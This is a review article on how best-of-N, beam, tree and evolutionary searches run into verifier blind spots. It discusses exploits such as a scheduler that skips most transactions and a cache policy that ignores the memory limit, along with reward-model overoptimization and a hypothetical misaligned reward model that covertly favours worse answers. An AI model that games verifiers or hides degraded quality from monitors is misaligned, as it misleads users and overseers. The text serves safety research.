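# Adaptive Search and the Blind Spots of Imperfect Verifiers

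## What are verifiers, blind spots and adaptive search?

In work on language models, a verifier is anything that scores a candidate output, such as a set of unit tests, a simulator, or a second model trained to predict human judgements. Every practical verifier has blind spots, which are bad outputs that it gives high scores. Adaptive search is any procedure that uses the scores of earlier candidates to decide which candidates to generate next. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for programs that schedule transactions with high throughput. The highest-scoring program scored five times the baseline by placing 3 of the 300 transactions and skipping the rest.

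That search was adaptive, since the model kept editing the programs that had scored best so far. Parallel sampling, which draws every candidate independently and ignores earlier scores, can find the same trick by luck. The question is whether feedback leads a search to such outputs sooner, and whether it makes the search more likely to return them. The answer isn't obvious, because adaptive search looks for high scores, and both these outputs and good ones have them. A search that reaches good outputs quickly may settle there.

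### Verifiers and what they miss

The generator is the model that writes the candidates. Given a query x, it produces an output y, and the verifier returns a score V(x, y). *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) contrasts V with a hypothetical verifier V* that is always right. True quality is the score V* would give. In most real tasks V* is impractical to run or does not exist, so experimenters use something stronger than V instead, such as hidden tests or an answer key.

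Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, which are verifiers that learn to score from human or model judgements. They treated one large reward model's scores as the true quality, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized outputs to score well on the smaller models. This makes the gap between score and true quality easy to measure, but it cannot show where the large model itself departs from what people want.

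A blind spot is a set of outputs that the verifier scores much higher than their true quality deserves, and an exploit is one output from that set. Neither term implies intent. For example, a language model stores information about the tokens it has read in a *KV cache*, and an eviction policy chooses what to keep under a memory limit. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), two of four search runs found exploits. Their policies exactly matched the score of an uncompressed cache because they kept everything, and the evaluator did not check the memory limit. Adding one check fixed this.

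A verifier's error rate and the direction of its errors depend on what it compares. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based answer checker produced 10.4% false negatives (correct answers rejected) and no false positives (wrong answers accepted). A language model doing the same job produced 33.6% false positives. Only false positives create blind spots. For example, some language-model judges approve a response that consists of a single colon.

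A verifier's error rate also depends on the generator whose answers it checks. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured the share of a generator's wrong answers that a fixed verifier accepts. On school-level maths problems, this share rose from 0.12 with a generator of 0.5 billion parameters to 0.55 with one of 14 billion, because the stronger model's mistakes looked more like correct work. A verifier that did well with an older generator may therefore do badly with a newer, stronger one.

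These failures don't show up in the verifier's own results. Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small model on a stronger model's corrections of answers that a verifier had rejected. The verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% while the true rate moved between 14% and 32%. They could tell only because they had kept an answer key that the verifier had no access to. Experiments on search also need an independent check, because without one, researchers can't distinguish an answer that exploits the verifier from a correct one.

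### Noise and systematic error

Verifier errors can be random or systematic, and the two kinds affect a search very differently. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is actually correct. They call it systematic if its probability also depends on other features of the output or query, such as whether the output contains a certain word.

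The transaction task has both. A companion paper, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), explains that each evaluation draws one random workload, so a program can score well because it drew an easy one. Scoring the winners again on fresh workloads removes that luck, but it doesn't catch the program that skips its work, because that program does so on every workload.

There is a simple model of what noise does. Suppose the score is true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then, as Gao and colleagues show, the expected true quality of an output with score s is

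$$E[X \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, an output that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better, but true quality still rises with the score. In their experiments, true quality rose at first, then fell while the score kept climbing. This second stage is known as overoptimization. Either the noise did not fit the model, or something other than noise caused the fall. They mainly attribute the fall to optimization producing outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data, for which its scores no longer tracked quality.

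Noise can still make a search's scores misleading. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compared random search with CMA-ES, an adaptive method that shifts its sampling towards the best candidates found. During the search, the best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 and the best random one 0.610. On fresh random seeds, all three CMA-ES finalists fell, by 0.096 to 0.179, and all three random-search finalists rose. The final CMA-ES winner scored 0.596 and the random-search winner 0.632. Three finalists per method is very few, and there is no good reason for selected candidates to improve when retested, so chance played some part. Even so, CMA-ES lost its entire lead with no blind spot involved.

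A systematic error can steer a search toward more wrong answers because similar outputs share the error. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found that each type of verifier bug it studied let through a recognizable family of wrong answers. Once one member of the family has scored well, a search that produces variations on its best candidates will tend to produce more of the family. Noise cannot steer a search this way, because a lucky score gives no information about the next candidate. Some errors fall between these two cases, repeating exactly whenever the verifier scores the same output but following no pattern across outputs. A search can return an output with such an error, but finding one does not help it find another.

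The clearest demonstration comes from training rather than search. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic problems with a verifier whose errors they controlled. Randomly flipping the reward mostly delayed learning, but a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python" did far more damage. By Gupta and Joshi's figures, models trained with it ended up solving 0.6% of problems at the first try, against 85.6% with a correct verifier. They had learned to write Python-like code with an invented result underneath. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the share ended at 64.3%, since a model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum. When a trigger worked only half the time, the models did not learn to use it. These numbers do not carry over to search, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged, but the same principle should apply, that a search can follow an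 error only if the error is consistent enough to show up in the scores.

Asking several verifiers, or the same one several times, helps with random errors, but when the verifiers share a blind spot, more votes mostly confirm the mistake. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500 get past at least six of eight language-model judges.

### What feedback each search uses

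Best-of-N is the standard form of parallel sampling. It draws N candidates, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score, so the verifier has no effect on which candidates the generator writes. If each attempt is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one is correct is $1-(1-p)^N$. The average of this chance over problems is called coverage, and it is the highest accuracy any verifier can achieve by choosing among the candidates.

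Beam search builds answers piece by piece. It extends each of several partial answers in several ways, scores the results, keeps the top few and permanently discards the rest. The feedback usually comes from a process reward model, which scores the steps of an unfinished solution. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model with this kind of help about matched a 32-billion-parameter one on three maths datasets. Some beam searches use a verifier only at the end. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that ranks partial answers by the generator's own probabilities and uses a reward model only for the final choice, so a blind spot in the reward model cannot affect the earlier steps.

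Tree search also works on partial answers but can go back to a branch it had left. In Monte Carlo tree search, the best-known kind, the procedure walks down the tree to a promising point, adds new steps there, plays them out to estimate their value, and passes the result back up. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, give the usual rule for choosing a step a from a state s, which is to pick the one with the largest

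$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

Q is the estimated future reward of the step, N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s,a) counts uses of the step, and c sets how much the search favours steps it has rarely tried. Earlier scores affect later visits through Q, so an inflated early score draws the search back to the same branch, while the second term draws it towards less-tried steps.

Bandit allocation is named after the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, studies a version in which many problems share one budget. The verifier accepts or rejects each attempt, and accepted problems leave the pool, so a false acceptance ends work on an unsolved problem. The record of failures helps decide which remaining problem gets the next attempt, but each attempt at a given problem is still an independent draw.

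In evolutionary search, a language model edits whole candidates, usually programs. The search archives the candidates that score best and includes some of them in later prompts for the model to improve. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems known for discoveries in mathematics and algorithms, work this way. The feedback is the score of each finished program, which determines whether the search builds on that program.

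Iterative revision keeps rewriting a single output. In the version described in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), each new attempt at a software fix starts from the best fix so far and the verifier's explanation of why that fix failed. The new attempt replaces the best fix only if it scores strictly higher. Such feedback can be much richer than a number. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) lists written criticism and the results of running code as examples, and reuses the judgements that a verifier made while ranking candidates. This detail can give the generator more information from each call, both about the task and about what the verifier happens to score highly.

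### Four ways to count speed

Which search method is faster can depend on the unit used to measure speed. Counting verifier calls makes sense when checking takes most of the compute. For example, *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) reports higher accuracy than best-of-N or beam search with 44% fewer verifier calls.

Counting tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, also measures the generator's work, which matters because adaptive methods often use longer prompts. Oved and colleagues found that one program from an evolutionary search used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000, because the evolutionary prompt includes the program under revision and part of the archive. At an average ratio of about six to one, a search that reached an exploit in a third as many programs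 as parallel sampling would still have used twice as many tokens. In one of their fifteen comparisons, evolution's score was 1.02 times that of sampling at equal numbers of programs, 1.01 at equal numbers of model calls and 0.99 at equal tokens. The last figure's confidence interval includes a tie, so it doesn't show that sampling was better, but which method scored higher did change with the unit. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting generation, evaluation, verification and elapsed time separately, which at least lets readers do their own conversion.

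KL divergence measures how far the distribution of returned outputs has moved from the generator's own. For best-of-N the usual formula is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. That gives about 5.9 for a thousand samples and about 10 for sixty thousand, so taking 60 times as many samples adds only about 4. Gao and colleagues compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator's weights to raise the score. Per unit of KL divergence, reinforcement learning both improved and damaged true quality much more slowly. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare different methods, because a distribution can move a long way without affecting the score.

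The last unit is score gained. The two methods in that study looked far more alike when plotted against the verifier's score, though reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between score and true quality and later reached a higher peak in true quality. This unit separates two claims about adaptive search. It might reach exploits in fewer calls simply because its score climbs faster, with the same true quality as best-of-N at each score. Or its outputs might be worse than best-of-N's at the same score, which would mean that feedback steers the search towards the verifier's errors in particular. Stopping earlier could fix the first problem but not the second.

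### Three outcomes

The time to the first exploit is the budget, in whichever unit it is measured, that a search uses before it generates its first exploit. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies a similar quantity, the budget a search uses before a resource-intensive verifier gives its first positive. The difference is that an exploit is a false positive.

The share of candidates that are exploits shows whether the search stays in a blind spot once it has found one. In the worst run on the transaction task, over a third of the candidates had the same score as the exploit. The third outcome, and the one that directly affects the user, is the gap between the returned output's score and its true quality.

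A search can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another. It may generate an exploit in its first minute but never return it, because a correct solution scores higher. Best-of-N may draw ten thousand candidates, only one of which is an exploit, and return that one.

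## How fast does independent sampling run into a verifier's errors?

Best-of-N is the baseline for judging any search that uses feedback, and a few lines of probability describe most of its behaviour. Suppose each sample has probability p of being an exploit that outscores everything else the generator writes. Best-of-N then returns an exploit whenever it draws at least one, which happens with probability

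$$1-(1-p)^N \le Np.$$

If p = 1/10,000, a hundred samples give about a 1% chance of returning an exploit, and ten thousand give about 63%. As long as Np is well below one, doubling the number of samples roughly doubles the risk. After that the risk levels off, because a second exploit in the same batch does no further harm.

This is the worst case, because the exploit outscores every correct answer. If some correct answers scored higher, a large batch would usually contain one, and best-of-N would return it instead.

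Best-of-N sampling can return an unsafe output even when the verifier's average error is low. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, construct an example with two possible outputs, a safe one and an unsafe one of probability ε. A safety filter wrongly passes the unsafe output, and a reward model scores it above the safe one. Both models' average errors shrink to zero as ε does, yet with 3/ε samples, best-of-N returns the unsafe output 95% of the time.

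### The factor-N bound

Best-of-N cannot make any output more than N times as likely as the generator makes it. It can only return an output it has drawn, and the chance of drawing that output in N tries is at most N times the chance in one. This bound holds however bad the verifier is, and it applies to a whole blind spot as well as to a single exploit. If the generator writes something from a blind spot once in a billion samples, best-of-1,000 will return such an output at most once in a million runs.

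The bound requires every sample to come from the same distribution. A search that shows the generator earlier results changes the distribution of later candidates, so it can exceed the bound.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability. If no two outputs have the same score, best-of-N returns output y with probability

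$$F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N,$$

where F(y) is the probability that one sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. For the top-scoring output, F is 1 and F⁻ is 1 − p, which gives the formula at the start of this section. Only rare outputs near the top of the ranking get close to the full factor of N. Outputs in the middle of the ranking almost disappear, since the best of ten samples falls in the lower half less than 0.1% of the time.

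The KL divergence comes from the same ranking. Let u be the share of the generator's outputs that score below the returned one. For a single sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N it has density $Nu^{N-1}$, and the average logarithm of that density is

$$\ln N + (N-1)\,E[\ln u] = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. Suppose a generator has two equally likely outputs. Always returning the better one doubles its probability, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula gives 5.9 at a thousand samples. The formula is nearly exact when the N samples are unlikely to contain duplicates, as is usual with long texts.

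### Why Gaussian noise does little harm

Noise in the score follows a different law from rare exploits. The chance that a standard Gaussian error exceeds t is roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$, so among N errors about one will exceed t when $Ne^{-t^2/2} = 1$. Solving for t gives

$$t \approx \sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

The largest of N Gaussian errors therefore grows like the square root of 2 ln N, measured in standard deviations. This formula gives 3.0 for a hundred samples and 4.3 for ten thousand, a little above the true averages of about 2.5 and 3.9. That hundredfold increase in samples adds less than one and a half standard deviations to the largest error, but it can multiply the chance of returning a rare exploit by almost a hundred.

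When independent Gaussian noise varies as much as true quality does, the formula in the previous section implies that half of any score is noise on average. In units of the standard deviation of true quality, the highest-scoring of a hundred samples scores about 3.5 on average, with quality and noise each contributing about 1.8. The highest-scoring of ten thousand scores about 5.4, again half quality and half noise. As the number of samples grows, the score overstates quality by more, but the quality of the chosen sample also rises, from an average of zero for a random pick.

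A weaker version of this property holds for independent noise of any shape, as long as its distribution doesn't depend on the candidate's quality. A better candidate is then at least as likely to win as a worse one, so the winners are, on average, at least as good as the samples they came from. A particular winner can still be terrible, but best-of-N can do worse on average than a random pick only if the errors favour bad outputs.

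Quality can also rise and then fall without dropping below the random average. For example, a verifier might measure quality perfectly, except that it gives each sample a 1 in 10,000 chance of an enormous bonus. The highest-scoring of 100 samples would be, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations better than a random sample. The highest-scoring of 10,000 would be only about 1.6 better, because 63% of batches that size contain a bonus, and the bonus goes to samples regardless of quality.

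Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They call an error heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and they study the expected quality of outputs that score above a rising threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed, independent of quality, and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, expected quality returns to the generator's average as the threshold rises. This is because a very high score then almost always comes from a huge error, which carries no information about quality. If the errors are independent and have thin enough tails, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead grows without limit.

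They also looked for heavy tails in practice. On 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter chat model, scores from the Starling reward model were close to normally distributed. They then used the reward model's gradients to search for high-scoring token strings. The best string scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chat model's usual output, but its log-probability was about −1,340. By the factor-N bound, best-of-N would need more than 10⁵⁰⁰ samples to have a reasonable chance of returning it, so gradient search can reach inputs that independent sampling will never produce in practice.

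Thin-tailed scores suggest thin-tailed errors, but they are little evidence of whether the errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on quality.

### Errors that favour bad outputs

Wachi and colleagues study constrained best-of-N, a common method that draws N responses, discards those a safety model rejects, and returns whichever of the rest a reward model scores highest. They call it *safety hacking* when the returned response passes the safety model but is unsafe.

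In their toy version, 39% of candidates are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. Safe candidates have a true reward of 0.8, and the unsafe ones that pass have 0.2. The reward model adds Gaussian noise to the true reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for unsafe ones. The unsafe share of returned responses rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192, and average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200.

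The growth law for Gaussian errors explains this. A batch of 8,192 contains about 82 unsafe candidates that pass, with a top score of around 2.6, and about 3,200 safe ones, with a top score of about 1.5. The unsafe candidates reach higher scores because the verifier's errors vary more on unsafe outputs, even though neither group's errors are heavy-tailed on their own.

The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to generate 256 responses to each of 714 harmful prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and ranked the rest with the Beaver reward model. They used a second safety classifier as a proxy for ground truth. The unsafe share of returned responses rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256, while the factor-N bound allowed for an increase to 100%.

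Replacing Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, reversed the trend, and the unsafe share fell to 6.8% with the same responses and filter. In 1.6% of cases under either reward model, only unsafe responses passed the filter, so best-of-N had to return one. The difference came from cases where an unsafe response won even though a safe one had also passed, which made up 11.7% of cases under Beaver and 5.3% under Skywork. More sampling therefore does not always increase exploitation, even when the filter lets exploits through. A less greedy selection rule also reduced the problem with Beaver, but it did worse than ordinary best-of-N with Skywork.

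Someone who controls the verifier could make its errors favour bad outputs on purpose. Suppose a weak but honest judge gives a score W, and its correlation with true quality Q is 0.5. A misaligned reward model ranks candidates by W − tQ, so it mostly copies the judge but slightly prefers worse answers. If W and Q are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and unit variance, the average gains from best-of-N are proportional to

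$$\frac{1-0.5t}{\sqrt{1-t+t^2}} \;\text{ for } W \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.5-t}{\sqrt{1-t+t^2}} \;\text{ for } Q.$$

At t = 0.25, selection keeps 97% of the gain in the judge's score but only about 55% of the gain in true quality. At t = 0.5, it keeps 87% of the gain in score and none of the gain in quality. Beyond that, each extra sample makes the returned answer worse on average, even though the judge's score continues to rise.

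A small bias does so much damage because it mostly changes choices between near-ties. The judge gives those candidates almost the same score, so choosing the worst of them lowers the score only slightly. Someone who monitored only that score would have trouble noticing the damage.

### Learned reward models

In experiments with ordinary reward models, true quality can decline even without an adversary. In 2022, Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality, and used "proxy" models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters as verifiers. They optimized against each proxy with best-of-N, using up to 60,000 samples, and separately with reinforcement learning.

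They found that two simple curves fitted the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and with α and β fitted separately for each method,

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

In the Gaussian model, quality grows in proportion to the square root of ln N and the KL divergence is about ln N, so quality should be proportional to d. The αd term in the first curve matches that prediction. The βd² term captures the later decline, and Gao and colleagues found that β shrank smoothly as the proxy got larger.

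*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* based the form of its best-of-N curve on data from up to 1,000 samples, and the form held when later tested on 60,000. On this curve, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. It returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Independent sampling therefore overoptimizes slowly: if quality peaked at a KL divergence of 4, best-of-N would reach the peak at about 150 samples but need about 24 million to lose the whole gain.

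A larger generator did not run into the verifier's errors faster. Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

Results on individual questions were much less regular than the averages. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Ranked by proxy score, the best of ten samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of a hundred was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an explanation of potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the right answer, a sponge.

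Reinforcement learning is a form of feedback, since each update to the generator depends on the scores of earlier outputs. It produces both improvement and damage more slowly per unit of KL divergence than independent sampling does, which might suggest that feedback exploits a verifier more slowly.

However, the two methods accumulate KL divergence in different ways. Best-of-N only selects among the original generator's outputs, so its divergence grows with the logarithm of N. Reinforcement learning changes the generator in small steps, each starting from the last. Gao and colleagues found that its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

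Some of that movement may be unrelated to the score. Suppose a generator opened one answer in a thousand with a particular greeting before training, and every answer with it afterward. That change alone would add 6.9 to the KL divergence, as much as best-of-N with 2,700 samples, even if the greeting had no effect on the verifier's score.

Comparing the two methods at equal proxy scores avoids this problem, and they looked more alike there. But the proxy score doesn't measure how many samples or how much compute each method used, so this comparison can't show which one exploits a verifier sooner.

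Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add something that the 2022 curves left out, the amount of data behind the reward model. In their theoretical model, responses have Gaussian true rewards, and the reward model learns from M comparisons between pairs of responses. With a KL divergence of at most K, the greatest possible gain in true reward grows like

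$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)}.$$

The two limits have separate causes. Moving a distance K from the generator can raise the average of a Gaussian reward by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and nothing distinguishes the rest. Selection can therefore do no better than the largest of about 2M Gaussian values, which is about $\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$ by the growth law above. Once K passes ln M, the comparisons provide no more information for further optimization.

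They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation and ln M explained 99.0%, a negligible difference. ln M was slightly ahead when the comparisons contained noise, while the square root of ln M did better for larger proxies with clean labels. M itself explained only 57%, and the square root of M explained 80%, so the gain clearly grows at a logarithmic pace, whichever logarithmic formula is right.

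The 2022 finding of a rise and a fall still holds, but a fixed limit on KL divergence makes little sense, because the useful limit grows with ln M. For best-of-N, the useful number of samples therefore grows roughly as a power of the number of comparisons, with an exponent between 1/2 and 1.

Aouad and colleagues also tested an idealized form of reinforcement learning, which reweights the generator's own samples towards high scores instead of training on them. The same law fitted about equally well. The contrast Gao and colleagues saw may therefore come more from how training changes the generator than from any general difference between the two objectives.

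### Tests that only pass or fail

A unit test gives only a pass or a fail, so an exploit can tie with a correct program but not outscore it. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, warned that tests can still pass wrong programs and fail correct ones. More sampling compensates for rejected correct programs, because another correct one may pass, but it cannot compensate for accepted wrong ones.

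Iyengar gives an exact formula. Let s be the chance that a sample passes, and a the chance that it passes and is correct. If the search returns a random passing sample from N, and nothing when none passes, the chance of returning a correct answer is

$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

As N grows, the bracket approaches one, so accuracy approaches a/s, the share of passing samples that are correct. Suppose the tests pass every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 71% of passing programs are correct on a problem the generator solves 20% of the time, but only 9% are correct on a problem it solves 1% of the time. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one program passes, but it doesn't change these shares.

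The ceiling hardly matters at small sampling budgets. Iyengar proves that, with N samples, false positives lower the success rate by at most N times the average false-positive rate. If that rate is one in a thousand, the loss with ten samples is at most one percentage point.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the ceiling using two sets of simple programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests served as the verifier, and a larger hidden set checked whether programs were correct. One incorrect program converted decimals to whole numbers and passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Others passed the original tests but failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. These are ordinary bugs that can arise without any search for weaknesses in the tests.

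Among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no number of samples checked with the same tests would bring those models up to GPT-4o's level.

Stroebl and colleagues then penalized wrong answers. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed lost four, and finding no passing program scored zero. Even with no penalty for extra samples, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. When the penalty for wrong answers was high enough, the best policy for some models was to make no attempts.

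This happens because later passes are more likely to be false. Attempts are independent, so the false-positive rate on any one problem stays the same. But the generator solves the easy problems within a few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard problems, where false positives are more likely. Across problems, the rate rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and only gradually for Code Llama, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

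In Iyengar's later results, the share of wrong programs that passed rose with ability across 17 models on HumanEval, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding about weaker models, which concerns the share of passing programs that were wrong.

For example, suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. About 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

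Reward models, unlike unit tests, have an adjustable threshold, and part of this pattern comes from where it is set. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a larger and a smaller model under 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19. After the threshold was adjusted so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, this was true under only 9, about what chance would produce.

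Stroebl and colleagues used human-written tests and left open what would happen with model-written ones. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied this for programming requests that contain a false premise. With 64 candidate programs, adding more model-written tests barely reduced the number of wrong selections, because the model that wrote them had accepted the same false premise and repeated the mistake in its tests.

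Graded scores make the eventual ceiling hard to predict. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, analyse it using the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers above a threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, for every threshold. If the curve leaves the origin with slope m and the generator is right with probability π, accuracy at unlimited N approaches

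$$\frac{m\pi}{m\pi + 1 - \pi}.$$

For a generator that is right 30% of the time, a slope of 10 gives 81% accuracy. A slope of 1 gives 30%, the same as a random pick, and a slope of 0 gives zero. When the slope is below 1, the verifier has a blind spot at the top of its scale, where the very highest scores go disproportionately to wrong answers.

Accuracy at small N depends on the opposite end of the curve, where the threshold rejects only the worst answers. One end does not determine the other, so two verifiers can give the same accuracy with a few samples and very different accuracy with many. Dorner and colleagues observed this on a school-level maths question. A test of best-of-8 therefore cannot show whether best-of-10,000 will run into an exploit.

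They also compared best-of-N with rejection sampling, which draws one answer at a time and stops at the first whose score passes a threshold. Rejection sampling uses earlier scores only to decide whether to continue. Under weak assumptions, it was more accurate than best-of-N for the same average number of samples, but both methods approached the same accuracy as that number grew. Using scores only to decide when to stop changes how quickly a search approaches the accuracy limit set by the verifier, but not the limit itself.

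## When does feedback make a search reach those errors sooner?

Suppose an exploit needs three features, and each appears independently in 1% of samples. The probability that a single sample has all three is 0.01³, or one in a million, so parallel sampling needs about a million draws to produce the exploit.

Now suppose the score rises a little with each feature, and a search can keep the features it has while it redraws the rest. If the search works on one feature at a time, each takes about 100 draws on average, so the exploit takes about 300. If it instead redraws all the missing features at once and keeps any that turn up, the average for the exploit falls to about 183 draws.

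The saving comes entirely from the intermediate scores. If the score changes only when all three features are present, a candidate with one or two scores no better than a candidate with none, and every draw still has a one-in-a-million chance. If the score first changes at two features, the search needs about 3,400 draws to find a pair by luck and about 100 more to find the last feature.

Feedback can also prevent a search from finding an exploit. Part of an exploit may break the program, so that adding one feature alone lowers the score. A search that changes one feature at a time and rejects any change that lowers the score will then never reach the exploit, while parallel sampling still finds it after about a million draws. If an exploit needs only one feature, both methods take about 100 draws, because feedback doesn't help until that feature appears.

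### Choosing at every step

Step-by-step generation can produce much larger speed-ups. Suppose a solution has H steps, and at each step the generator writes k candidates and the search keeps the highest-scoring one. By the factor-N bound, each choice makes a given step at most k times as likely, so H choices can make a whole output up to $k^H$ times as likely. The search generates kH steps, about as much text as k full solutions, but needs H times as many verifier calls.

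With k = 4 and H = 10, the limit is 4¹⁰, or about a million. Best-of-4 generates the same amount of text but can make an output at most 4 times as likely.

How much this matters in practice depends on how rare the steps are. The table assumes a ten-step exploit in which each step scores higher than the alternatives.

| Probability of each step | One sample | Best-of-4 | Best of 4 at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
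| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 billion | 4 in 10 billion | 1 in 43,000 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻²⁰ | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The gain is closest to a million in the bottom row, where the search is still very unlikely to find the exploit. In the top row the gain is only about 540, but that is enough to raise the chance of finding the exploit from about 0.1% to 52%. Parallel sampling would need about 760 full solutions to have the same chance.

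Beirami and colleagues give the corresponding bound on KL divergence. Choosing the best of k at each of H steps moves the output distribution by at most

$$H\left(\ln k - \frac{k-1}{k}\right),$$

which is H times the bound for ordinary best-of-k. For k = 4 and H = 10 this comes to 6.4, a figure that ordinary best-of-N reaches at about 1,600 samples. This is far below a million because KL divergence averages over everything the search returns, and few outputs gain the full factor at every step.

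*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports these bounds for a method that chooses among blocks of 16 tokens. The bound is 2.9 with two candidates per block and 27.7 with sixteen. For best-of-N, which chooses among whole responses, the bound is only 1.8 with sixteen responses, and reaching 27.7 would take about three trillion.

The advantage is easiest to see when the score is an average over the parts of an output, so each part earns partial credit. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses this case. Suppose an output has 100 symbols, and each earns a point with probability one half. Drawing every symbol twice and keeping the better one gives 75 points on average. A whole sequence drawn at random scores 75 or more about once in 3.5 million tries. The number of whole sequences needed for a fixed gain grows exponentially with length,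 while the number of draws per symbol stays constant. The paper notes that the rewards of real language models are almost certainly not additive, so this is an extreme case.

### What the speed-up requires

Feedback makes a search reach these errors sooner only if partial credit leads it towards the blind spot. This is likely when a verifier rewards pieces of a task separately. *SpecBench* (2026), a study of coding agents on long projects, tracked the gap between how programs scored on validation tests and how they performed in real-world use. More search did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often grew worse. *SpecBench* attributes this to tests that reward completing individual features more than making them work together. The trend over time can't show how much of this was due to feedback and how much to a larger budget, but such tests do provide the intermediate scores that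 an adaptive search needs.

Credit for a step also has to arrive while the search is still choosing that step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the generator writes zeros and ones at random, and the true reward is the share of ones. The verifier's score is based on this reward, but for a partial answer it leaves out the latest digit. All candidates for the next digit get the same score, so stepwise selection returns exactly what the generator would have written without a verifier. With the same delay, the scores would not guide the search toward an exploit either.

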